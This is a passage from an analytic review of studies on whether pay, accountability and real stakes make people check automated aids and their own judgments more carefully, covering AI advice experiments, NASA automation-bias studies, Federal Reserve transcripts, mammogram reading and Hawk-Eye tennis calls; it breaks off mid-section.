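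The fixed bonus was also easy to exploit because Holstein and colleagues misjudged how long people would take. They assumed that solving a photograph would take 20 seconds, so that in five minutes a person could solve 15 or accept the AI's label for all 30. If half the answers were right either way, doubling the pay for a person's own correct answers would make both strategies earn the same. But people on the fixed bonus got through 27 photographs on average, at about 11 seconds each. Copying the AI's label through the second screen took little extra time and doubled the reward whenever the label was right.

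The targeted bonus made copying less profitable, because it was available only where the AI was likely to be wrong. Where people were better than the AI, accuracy was about seven points higher with the targeted bonus than with ordinary pay. Across all photographs, accuracy was 65.3% with the targeted bonus, 64.3% with ordinary pay and 63.2% with the fixed bonus. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance in groups of 60. Even the seven-point gain would not pass an ordinary significance test. The targeted bonus also increased mental effort, and people who had it finished 24 photographs, compared with 25 on ordinary pay. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs finished gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus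 and 16 with ordinary pay.

The effect on acceptance is therefore well established, but any effect on accuracy is small and uncertain. An institution that rewarded reviewers for independent judgments to prevent rubber-stamping could likewise fail to improve accuracy. For example, a building official could write her own report on every plan but copy the engineer's conclusion into it.

### When almost all the advice is wrong

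Refusing advice is a good policy when the advice is nearly always bad. Marcoccia and colleagues used such advice to test whether stakes could also restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". About 2,500 people across three experiments answered six questions about films. Some earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". The others had no money at stake. About half of the participants in each experiment had no AI to consult.

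In the first experiment, participants read the payment rule once and could ask for the AI's advice. In the second, the screen repeated the rule with every question. In the third, the AI's answer also appeared automatically. Each cell in the table gives the result without stakes first, then the result with stakes.

| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | No | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
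| | Yes | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Rule repeated | No | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| | Yes | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| | Yes | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

In the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask for advice, financial stakes reduced requests from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in the first and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the second. Accuracy with the AI rose by five to seven points in all three experiments, but accuracy without it rose only in the first. Paying people for accuracy couldn't help them recall a forgotten detail of a film, but it could make them more careful about repeating what the AI had told them.

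The gain recovered only about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. It is also weak evidence of participants' ability to spot errors. The AI was almost never right, so a participant who distrusted everything it said would have done as well as one who could recognise its errors. At work, where most recommendations may be sound, general distrust would produce many false alarms.

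Stakes had a smaller effect on how often people answered "I don't know." Marcoccia and colleagues had expected stakes to encourage this answer mainly among people without the AI, but the effect did not differ significantly between people with and without it. In the second experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by nine points without the AI and six with it. Even when mistakes cost them money, people who had the AI gave this answer far less often than people who didn't.

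Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with both the AI and money at stake almost always answered, though they were right at most 17% of the time. At the announced rates, they would have lost about six cents per question on average, but nothing if they had always said they didn't know.

Their confidence helps explain why. In the first experiment, the only one of the three to measure confidence, people with the AI and money at stake rated theirs at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for people with the same stakes but no AI. Someone who really had a 74% chance of being right should answer, and increasing both the reward and the penalty would not change that. The sums were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger ones or a threat to people's reputations would have more effect.

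## Students and pilots told they would answer for their errors

A participant may lose ten cents for a wrong answer about a film, but nobody will ask her to explain the mistake. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied whether people use an automated aid more carefully when they expect to answer for their performance. They tested students in one experiment and airline pilots in another, and got different results.

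### A flying task with an imperfect aid

In the student experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such a task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone and another whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map. An automated aid in one corner of the screen announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers warned students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

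In one experiment, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six. A student makes an *omission error* if she fails to respond to an event the aid did not announce. She makes a *commission error* if she follows an instruction that the instruments contradict. Commission errors are closer to misses in approval decisions, because the student accepts a flawed proposal. Omission errors show what a reviewer overlooks when she checks only what a tool has flagged.

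The students in that experiment received no instructions about accountability, so their results show how common these errors were without them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

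Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't have it. But someone who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88. Students with the aid responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events where it failed, and made about five mistakes on events it handled correctly.

In the accountability experiment, the researchers made some students, but not others, feel accountable for their overall performance, their accuracy or their speed. According to *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, students who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Lower error rates went with more frequent instrument checks. Response times did not differ between the groups,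 so the extra checks took little time.

The objection predicts this result, and a change in the students' decision threshold can't easily explain it. A student who merely became more suspicious of the aid could have avoided commission errors by ignoring its instructions. But suspicion alone would not have helped her notice that a gauge had entered the red zone when the aid gave no alert, because she had to look at the gauge to see that.

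The task was also well suited to showing a benefit of accountability, because every student had learned to read the gauges and could find the correct answer by glancing at one. Few reviewers can check a proposal as easily or with as much certainty.

Other attempts to make students check achieved little. Skitka describes an experiment on the same task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Errors did not fall significantly when students had a second crew member, saw an on-screen reminder to verify, or were told they must check everything the aid told them. Teaching them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those told to check everything and 3.8 for those with ordinary training. The training did not significantly reduce omission errors.

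The result of the student experiment still informs practical advice. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites accountability for performance or accuracy as having reduced *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. But early reports were less clear about what caused the improvement. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, and Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, report that people who *perceived* themselves as accountable made fewer errors. The later paper attributes the students' improvement to what the researchers had made them accountable for. The two comparisons gave different results for the pilots.

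### Airline pilots and the feeling of being accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in a flight simulator. The researchers told one group that they would monitor and evaluate the pilots' use of the automated systems, then interview them and ask them to justify their performance and strategies. They told the other group only that the study was about the pilot's role in automated cockpits, and that a broken computer prevented them from collecting performance data. To make this convincing, they turned the video camera away and switched off the monitors at the observation station.

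These instructions did not significantly change the pilots' performance. In a questionnaire after the flights, the pilots reported how accountable they had felt for their performance and their use of the automation. Those who reported feeling more accountable were significantly more likely to have double-checked the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer omission errors.

The instructions may have had so little effect because airline pilots regularly answer to examiners and employers. Those in the "non-accountable" group may have felt accountable anyway and flown as carefully as they would on any assessed flight. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because airline pilots are hard to recruit in large numbers.

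The finding about felt accountability can't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more. The researchers decided which instructions each pilot heard, but not how accountable she felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also answered the questionnaire after flying, so a pilot who remembered checking carefully may have concluded that she had felt accountable. And when researchers search their data for other patterns after the main comparison fails, they are likely to find some by chance.

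Both findings could occur even if accountability had no effect. Suppose half of all pilots are careful by temperament. They check 80% of what the automation does and say they feel accountable. The other half check 40% and say they don't. If each experimental group has equal numbers of both types and the instructions change nobody's behaviour, both groups will check 60% on average. But if the researchers sort the same pilots by their questionnaire answers, they will find a difference of 40 percentage points.

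Similarly, those of Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They too answered after the task, so this correlation has the same weakness.

In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues conclude that accountability helps professionals if they internalise it, and that imposing it is not enough. They advise airlines to build a culture that supports accountability for how pilots reach decisions, and to teach pilots which instruments to check and where to find the information. The training advice is sensible, since pilots can't check information they don't know how to find. But the study does not show that changing how accountable pilots feel would change how much they check.

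### Later experiments

A later experiment seems to support the student result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates had to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. With four combinations of accountability and reliability, each group had only about 13 students. The difference could also have disappeared partly or wholly because accountable students did worse with the better aid, rather than better with the poorer one. A total count of errors also combines attacks on friends with failures to recognise enemies, so a student who became more reluctant to fire would make fewer of the first and more of the second.

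Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that in earlier studies the researcher was present as an authority figure, which seldom matches conditions at work. Participants might have checked more because of that presence, whether or not they expected to justify themselves later. Wilkins had 40 participants play a computer game alongside an automated partner, with no authority figure present. Wilkins told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data.

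The promise of an interview significantly affected how many resources players shared, their own scores and their partner's scores. It did not significantly change the combined score, so it may have moved points between the two players without making the pair more successful. It also did not significantly change how prepared players said they were to justify their decisions. The instructions therefore seemed to affect behaviour without changing the reported feeling of accountability, whereas in the pilot study people who felt accountable behaved differently but the instructions had no effect. Wilkins tested 11 outcomes, so a few significant results are weak evidence, and he calls his findings inconclusive. He adds that most experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

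In an experiment reported in *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose among job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard that analysed the applicants' data. Some participants received general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly. Those who read about their responsibility did not, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

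People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and more capable people may do both. Participants who knew about possible errors also thought their decisions were better, but their opinions are weaker evidence than the quality of the applicants they chose.

Responsibility differs from accountability, so the result doesn't show that accountability fails. Wilkins, drawing on earlier work, defines responsibility as an explicit obligation. A notice that reads "you are responsible for this decision" states such an obligation, but it doesn't mean that anyone will ask questions about the decision. Information about errors gives a reviewer a reason to expect that checking will be worthwhile. In Skitka's experiment too, teaching people about errors worked better than ordering them to check.

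### When having to answer improves thinking

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how accountability affects judgment. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and cares more about how people reach a decision than which decision they reach.

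Tetlock showed in a 1983 experiment that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read evidence from a murder case and judged how guilty the defendant was. The order of the evidence affected the judgments of those who never had to justify them, and it had as much effect on those who were told only after reading the evidence that they would have to. It had no effect on those who knew from the start. Those who learned late had already interpreted the evidence, and expecting to explain themselves didn't make them reinterpret it.

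Accountability can make people defensive once they have committed to an opinion. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found in 1989 that people who had already stated their views spent more of their effort justifying them. An inquiry into a collapsed floor comes long after the official approved the plan. Unless she expected an inquiry when she read the plan, it is more likely to make her defend her decision well than to have improved it.

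The audience's views matter because agreement is often the easiest way to satisfy an audience. In another experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to discuss political questions with a liberal or a conservative moved their stated views towards their listener's. Participants gave more complex reasons, with more attention to arguments on both sides, when they didn't know the listener's views. An official whose manager obviously wants the backlog cleared knows what her listener thinks. Wilkins remarks that people outside the laboratory usually know their audience, whether managers or voters.

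Even under the right conditions, accountability corrects only some kinds of error. Lerner and Tetlock argue that it helps when people err because they aren't thinking hard enough or aren't considering how their reasoning might be wrong. It doesn't teach people a method they never learned, and neither did high pay in Nairobi.

Accountability can also increase errors when the wrong decision is easier to defend. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted students' grades from useful information mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details influenced accountable participants more, apparently because they tried to use all the information they were given. A building official who expects to be questioned might reject sound plans because of harmless oddities. She might also follow a recommendation because that is the easiest choice to defend. This is a particular concern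 with judges who set bail.

### Accountability for the method or the result

Most reviewers control how they examine a proposal but only partly control how it turns out. An official can check a plan thoroughly before approving it, and the floor may still collapse because the builder used weak concrete. Her colleague can sign a plan without reading it and have nothing go wrong. Process accountability would distinguish between them, whereas outcome accountability would punish only the careful official.

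Outcomes can also be visible for only one kind of error. An accident may reveal that the official approved a bad plan, but her superiors will seldom learn that she rejected a good one. Holding her accountable for outcomes therefore raises the penalty only for approving bad plans, so she rejects plans on weaker evidence of a problem.

Some early experiments found advantages in process accountability, which means judging people on how they decide rather than on the result. Simonson and Staw (1992) had students decide how much more money to put into a product after an earlier investment had gone badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put in less than those who expected to be judged on the result. The second group may have been gambling on a recovery that would prove their first choice right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability improved some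 aspects of people's probability judgments, while accountability for outcomes brought no comparable benefit.

The largest comparison reached a different conclusion. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, judging people on their reasoning encouraged them to share knowledge that helped others forecast accurately. Judging them on both produced more accurate forecasts than judging reasoning alone, and better knowledge sharing than judging accuracy alone.

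The difference may depend on how quickly and reliably results come in. A tournament forecaster makes many predictions and learns whether each was right, so bad luck on one question matters little and she can discover which methods work. Someone who approves one large project a year has far fewer chances to learn. Process accountability also depends on judges who can recognise good reasoning. If they reward forecasters for following approved guidelines, few will have much reason to try a better method.

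The flight experiments don't settle the matter either. Accountability for accuracy, which is close to outcome accountability, helped the students. Expecting to justify their strategies as well as their performance did not significantly help the pilots. But the gauges in the students' task were always right, so following the right procedure also produced the right result. The distinction between process and outcome accountability matters much more when careful work can end badly.

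### Publishing the Federal Reserve's discussions

Reviewers at work may face audiences that want different things from them. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, is an unusual example. For years its staff had recorded meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993 members learned that transcripts of past meetings still existed. The committee then agreed to publish transcripts after a delay of about five years. From then on, members knew that journalists, economists and possible future employers would eventually read what they said.

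Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared meetings before and after the change. They used a program that groups words into topics when they tend to occur together, and measured how much each speaker talked about each topic. They also counted references to numbers, and the questions and comments members made during discussion.

Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones because a simple comparison of the two periods could mix the effect of publication with changes in the economy. New members still have a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. Any improvement in preparation and any increase in conformity should therefore be larger among them.

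Each effect appeared in a different part of the meeting. When members took turns describing the economy, newer members covered a wider range of topics after the change and cited more numerical data, compared with their experienced colleagues. Members could prepare these contributions in advance, and the newer ones seem to have done so more thoroughly. When the committee debated interest rates, newer members took less part and raised a narrower range of topics, closer to those chosen by the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

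Greenspan had always heard what members said, but now a weak argument or a failed challenge to him would eventually become public. A member could reduce that risk by preparing more or by saying less. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, also found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change.

Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which effect was larger by measuring how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others, including Greenspan, talked about later. Newer members became more influential after the change. If they had only become more timid, their influence would probably have fallen, so the researchers conclude that better preparation probably outweighed greater conformity.

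This evidence is indirect. A member can influence which topics others discuss without helping them reach a better decision, and word counts miss objections that nobody raises. Comparing newcomers with experienced members removes the effect of events that affected everyone equally, but not of anything else that specifically changed newcomers' behaviour. Hansen and colleagues could observe that members came better prepared and challenged less, but without a reliable record of which interest rates were right, they could not tell whether the committee approved fewer bad proposals.

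## Radiologists reading mammograms in the clinic and in studies

Breast screening services take X-rays, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. A radiologist reads each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or pass it as normal. Within a year or two it usually becomes clear which women had breast cancer when they were screened, so these decisions can be checked in a way that interest rate decisions cannot.

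A radiologist misses a cancer by clearing a woman who has it, and raises a false alarm by recalling a healthy woman, which costs money, makes her anxious and may discourage her from returning for screening. Researchers usually report *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recall, and *specificity*, the share of healthy women whom they clear.

Radiologists also read mammograms in studies, where their decisions affect nobody's care. If the objection is right, they should do better in the clinic, even with the same images.

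### The same radiologists and the same images

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic. The researchers mixed these with mammograms that none of the nine had seen, and included many more cancers than in routine screening. They compared the recall decisions in the study with the original clinical ones.

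On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (P = .035) and differed less from one another there (P < .01). Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Screening Mammography* that sensitivity was higher in the clinic, meaning the radiologists caught a larger share of the cancers when their decisions affected patients.

This result supports the objection, but the clinical and study readings differed in more than their consequences. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, software that marks suspicious areas, in the clinic but not in the study. The software could raise sensitivity even if the radiologists looked no harder.

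Shared rules, more than greater care, may explain why radiologists differ less in the clinic than in studies. Screening services tell radiologists roughly how many women to recall. In an Australian laboratory study, *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists who were free to recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34.0%, although the guideline for a first screening is 10%. One likely reason is that no patient would be recalled. In a study, neither false alarms nor misses affect patients, so each radiologist can set whatever threshold she likes.

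The Australian radiologists also had no earlier mammograms of the same women for comparison. A shadow that has not changed in years is less worrying than a new one. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most previous research found that earlier mammograms reduced false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists found. The lack of earlier mammograms could therefore explain extra recalls in a study, but it is a poor explanation for extra missed cancers.

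How researchers choose the mammograms can also create a gap between the two settings. Suppose a radiologist catches a random 80% of cancers each time she reads. If researchers select only cancers that she caught in the clinic, her clinical score will be 100%, and she will catch about 80% when she rereads them. If they select equal numbers of catches and misses, her clinical score will be 50%, and she will seem to improve when she rereads them. Real cancers vary in difficulty, so these changes would be smaller but in the same direction.

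This problem affects the study by Soh and colleagues, which seems to contradict Gur's. Ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own clinical work. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between the clinic and the tests, though sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests. But the researchers had aimed to give each reader ten cancers that she had caught in the clinic and ten that she had missed. A typical reader's clinical sensitivity was therefore about 50% by design, and almost any second reading would have produced a higher figure. When five other experts read one of these sets, their median sensitivity was 70%.

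The agreement between readings is more informative. Soh and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 to 1. When experts read the same set of mammograms twice under identical test conditions, their agreement was 0.77. Agreement between their original clinical decisions and their test decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 when prior images were available and 0.69 when they weren't. Moving from the clinic to a test changed decisions only slightly more than reading the images again did. It also made little difference whether readers took the test at their usual workstation or in a laboratory.

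A larger American study found no difference in the share of cancers missed. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms. Depending on the set, radiologists caught 72% to 83% of the cancers in the test, compared with 73% to 83% when the same mammograms were read in the clinic. Specificity was 62% to 69% in the test and 47% to 62% in the clinic.

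The second result is weak evidence that real consequences made radiologists raise more false alarms, because different radiologists had made most of the clinical decisions and the mammograms were unusual. The participants' specificity averaged 91% in their ordinary work, but the clinics' specificity on this set was about 50%. The set must therefore have included many healthy women whom someone had already recalled, and a new reader would probably not recall some of them.

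Miglioretti and colleagues also found that radiologists' test scores were a poor guide to how they compared with one another in the clinic. Across all the test sets, the correlation between test and clinical performance was about 0.15 for both sensitivity and specificity. For sensitivity, it rose to 0.46 on the sets with fewer and more difficult cancers, when the researchers counted a recall as correct if an expert panel would have made it. Average results can therefore be similar in the two settings even when individuals' results differ greatly.

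### A Dutch prediction and what practice found

In 2000 Dutch radiologists recalled only 0.89% of women who had been screened before, the lowest rate in the world. Otten, Karssemeijer and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of recall rate on earlier screen detection of breast cancers*, estimated how many more cancers radiologists would find by recalling more women. Fifteen radiologists read 495 sets of mammograms that the Dutch screening programme had passed as normal, including 245 from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer.

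From these readings, the researchers predicted that a recall rate of 2% would increase detection from 4.20 to 4.52 cancers per 1,000 women. They predicted little further gain at higher rates, with 4.58 detected at 3% and 4.63 at 4%.

The programme adopted the 2% target. By 2011 it was recalling 2.14% of women and finding 6.3 cancers per 1,000, about 40% more than predicted. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, suggest that the laboratory setting may explain the difference. Otten's radiologists read a selected set of cases and knew their decisions would not affect anyone's treatment.

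However, the laboratory readings supplied only a small part of the prediction. The programme had already cleared every mammogram in the set, so the readings could only show how many extra cancers radiologists might find. They added just 0.32 per 1,000 to a starting figure of 4.20, which must have come from elsewhere, presumably the programme's own records. Detection actually rose by 2.1 per 1,000, so the readings could explain the whole gap only if they had underestimated the extra cancers more than sixfold.

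Other changes are more plausible causes. The programme had replaced film with digital images by 2011, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch reveal new data on recalls in breast screening* reports that this change generally increased detection, especially of less aggressive cancers. Otten, Fracheboud and colleagues (2013), in *Likelihood of early detection of breast cancer in relation to false-positive risk*, credit improved mammography and a new screening policy. Breast cancer may also have become more common among the women screened.

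Detection can also change with no laboratory involved. In later years, between 2011 and 2016, the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.0 per 1,000, while the recall rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. On the best available estimate, the extra recalls would account for less than 0.2 of the increase of 0.7 per 1,000.

That estimate comes from ROCS, a study that measured the trade-off during ordinary screening (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*). Twenty-one Dutch radiologists made their usual decisions in 2019 and also swiped across a bar on a tablet to show how suspicious each mammogram looked. A webcam photographed the case number so the researchers could later link each score to the woman's outcome. In a trial session, the tablet slowed the radiologist by about 8%.

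The final data contained 40,829 readings of mammograms from 32,980 women. In 315 of the readings, the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The radiologists had flagged 236 of these (75%) and 1.7% of the readings without cancer, which gives a detection ability (d′) of about 2.8. The 79 misses were not all failures of attention, because only about half of the cancers that appear between screenings are visible on the previous mammogram, according to Sechopoulos and colleagues.

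van der Waal and colleagues report detection ability as the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of cancers caught against the share of healthy women flagged, at every possible threshold. The area beneath it has a simple interpretation. If one picks a woman with cancer and a woman without at random, the AUC is the chance that the radiologist gave the woman with cancer the higher suspicion score. A radiologist who guessed would get 0.5, and one who always ranked them correctly would get 1. The average in ROCS was 0.91.

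The researchers also used the suspicion scores to calculate what would happen if radiologists changed their thresholds. On average, each radiologist flagged 2.26% of mammograms. The table shows the effect of changing that rate, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Change in share flagged | Change in cancers found per 1,000 | Women flagged per cancer gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
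| 1 point lower | −0.65 | 15 |
| 0.5 points lower | −0.27 | 19 |
| 0.5 points higher | +0.14 | 36 |
| 1 point higher | +0.29 | 34 |

The gains level off at a recall rate between 2% and 3%, as Otten and colleagues had predicted 21 years earlier from film images in a laboratory. The laboratory study was right about the general shape of the trade-off, but the level it predicted was too low. Otten's team expected that raising the recall rate from 2% to 3% would detect only 0.06 more cancers per 1,000, whereas ROCS suggests a gain several times larger from a similar change. However, Otten's figure is for the whole programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram, and the ROCS figure is for a single reader.

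Agreement about the shape helps set a target, but it doesn't show whether consequences make radiologists more perceptive. ROCS had no laboratory group, so the AUC of 0.91 can't show an effect of stakes. Radiologists can, however, change their thresholds when asked. Dutch radiologists roughly doubled their recall rate after the programme advised them to, although a missed cancer had not become any more serious.

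### Known cancers in ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided judging radiologists on cases selected by their own earlier decisions. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary work of an American hospital. They did this slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case before the system identified it.

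Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and this time half of the cases had cancer.

| | Ordinary work | Study session |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers when they believed the patients were real. This difference is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. In the study session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so poor images can't explain the misses.

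Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to the rarity of cancer. Like the people in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the radiologists may have been less willing to report a target because it was rare. People who seldom find anything also tend to stop looking sooner, so a radiologist may never see the cancer.

Reluctance to report a rare target is often sensible. Imagine a shadow that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. A woman with this shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer if half of the women examined have it, but only about a 3% chance if 0.3% of them do. Evans and colleagues compare this caution to doubting that a light in the sky is a flying saucer. In screening, however, this caution can be harmful, because a 3% chance of cancer may still justify further tests.

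Miglioretti and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gur and colleagues that also suggests rarity mainly affects the threshold. Fourteen radiologists read chest images in sets with five different rates of abnormality. The rate affected how confident they were that an abnormality was present, but not their AUC.

The mammogram results are slightly more compatible with a difference in detection ability. The error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the study session. With only 50 mammograms of each kind, this difference could well be due to chance. If it is real, the radiologists were somewhat better at telling cancers from healthy tissue when nothing depended on their decisions.

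The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, so it is hard to confirm that rarity caused the gap, as Miglioretti and colleagues observe. The clinic may have been busier or more distracting, and radiologists who knew they were in a study may have looked especially hard. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner comparison is practically impossible, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a realistic laboratory version would need thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that low motivation is an unlikely cause because radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

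### How much to credit to the consequences

Greater consequences could still have prevented some misses in the hospital. As explained earlier, rarer flaws change the best threshold in the same way as less serious misses. The study session included one woman with cancer for every healthy woman, while ordinary work included about one for every 99 healthy women. A radiologist who gave misses and needless recalls the same relative weight in both settings should therefore have required evidence about 99 times as strong before recalling a woman in ordinary work.

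The radiologists' thresholds moved much less than that. If we assume the bell curves used to calculate d′, their error rates imply that they required evidence only about twice as strong. They may have given a missed cancer far more weight, relative to a false alarm, when they thought a patient's life depended on it. But they may also have underestimated how many cancers the study session contained, or carried their clinical habits into it. Or people may adjust too little to changes in rarity. The data can't separate these explanations. Even the first would mean only that the consequences made radiologists readier to recall women, not that they helped them tell who had cancer.

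Gur's comparison remains the best evidence that radiologists are better at detecting cancer in the clinic than in studies. They caught more cancers in the clinic even though cancers were much rarer there, which makes the result more impressive in one respect. But software helped them in the clinic, and the choice of cases could have favoured the original decisions. Real consequences may explain some of the improvement, but the study doesn't show how much. The Dutch gap is even weaker evidence, because better images and other changes over a decade can account for it without any difference in how carefully radiologists read.

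The comparison also tests the effect of the size of the harm more than the effect of accountability. A missed cancer is a disaster for the patient, but her radiologist may not hear about it for years, if ever. Miglioretti and colleagues note that American radiologists often don't do the follow-up tests on women they recall, so they have few chances to learn how those decisions turned out. In a study, somebody checks every answer against the truth. Soh and colleagues list this scrutiny among the possible reasons why test results differ from clinical ones. A radiologist in a study may therefore have less at stake but still expect a more thorough check of her work.

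Studies also leave out penalties that may matter to radiologists personally. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an experiment on chest X-rays, acknowledges that it could not reproduce the legal and financial risks of a mistake.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases with known diagnoses into their screening to check its quality. A hospital could use the same method to test the effect of accountability directly, by telling a randomly chosen half of its radiologists that they would have to explain their decisions on these cases to a colleague. The patients, equipment and rarity of cancer would be the same for both groups.

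## Tennis officials whose calls can be publicly reversed

Since 2006, many professional tennis tournaments have let players challenge an official's call, which Hawk-Eye, a camera system, then settles. Hawk-Eye may reverse a mistaken call within seconds, in front of the players, the crowd and a television audience, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it years later or never. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how officials' calls changed when these challenges began.

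The officials are professionals doing their usual job, and every call has a correct answer. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to work out where each ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. It does this whether or not anyone challenges the call, and it was already recording some tournaments before players could challenge. The researchers could therefore measure officials' accuracy in the same way before and after the introduction of challenges, and count the mistakes that nobody disputed. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they have no advice to follow.

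Each call is a small approval decision in which the official accepts a shot as "in" or rejects it as "out". A mistaken "in" is therefore a miss, and a mistaken "out" is a false alarm.

### Why a reversed "out" causes more trouble

If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, reversing the call settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" is harder to correct because it stops play on a good shot. The chair umpire, who runs the match, must judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed. The players may dispute that ruling too, and a replay can't restore the interrupted rally.

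Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye upheld the call. They rarely ran out, so officials almost always knew that a player could challenge them. For the first couple of years, Hawk-Eye results did not count towards officials' formal evaluations. The main penalty for a reversal was probably embarrassment and an argument on court.

### More misses and fewer false alarms

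Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it, all played between 2005 and 2008. They inferred most of the original calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have called it "in". For successful challenges, they used tournament records to recover the call that Hawk-Eye had reversed.

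Before calls could be reviewed, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of the time when a ball landed out by less than 20 mm (under a third of its width). With review, this error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for ball speed, score and type of tournament. When a ball landed in by up to 20 mm, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review.

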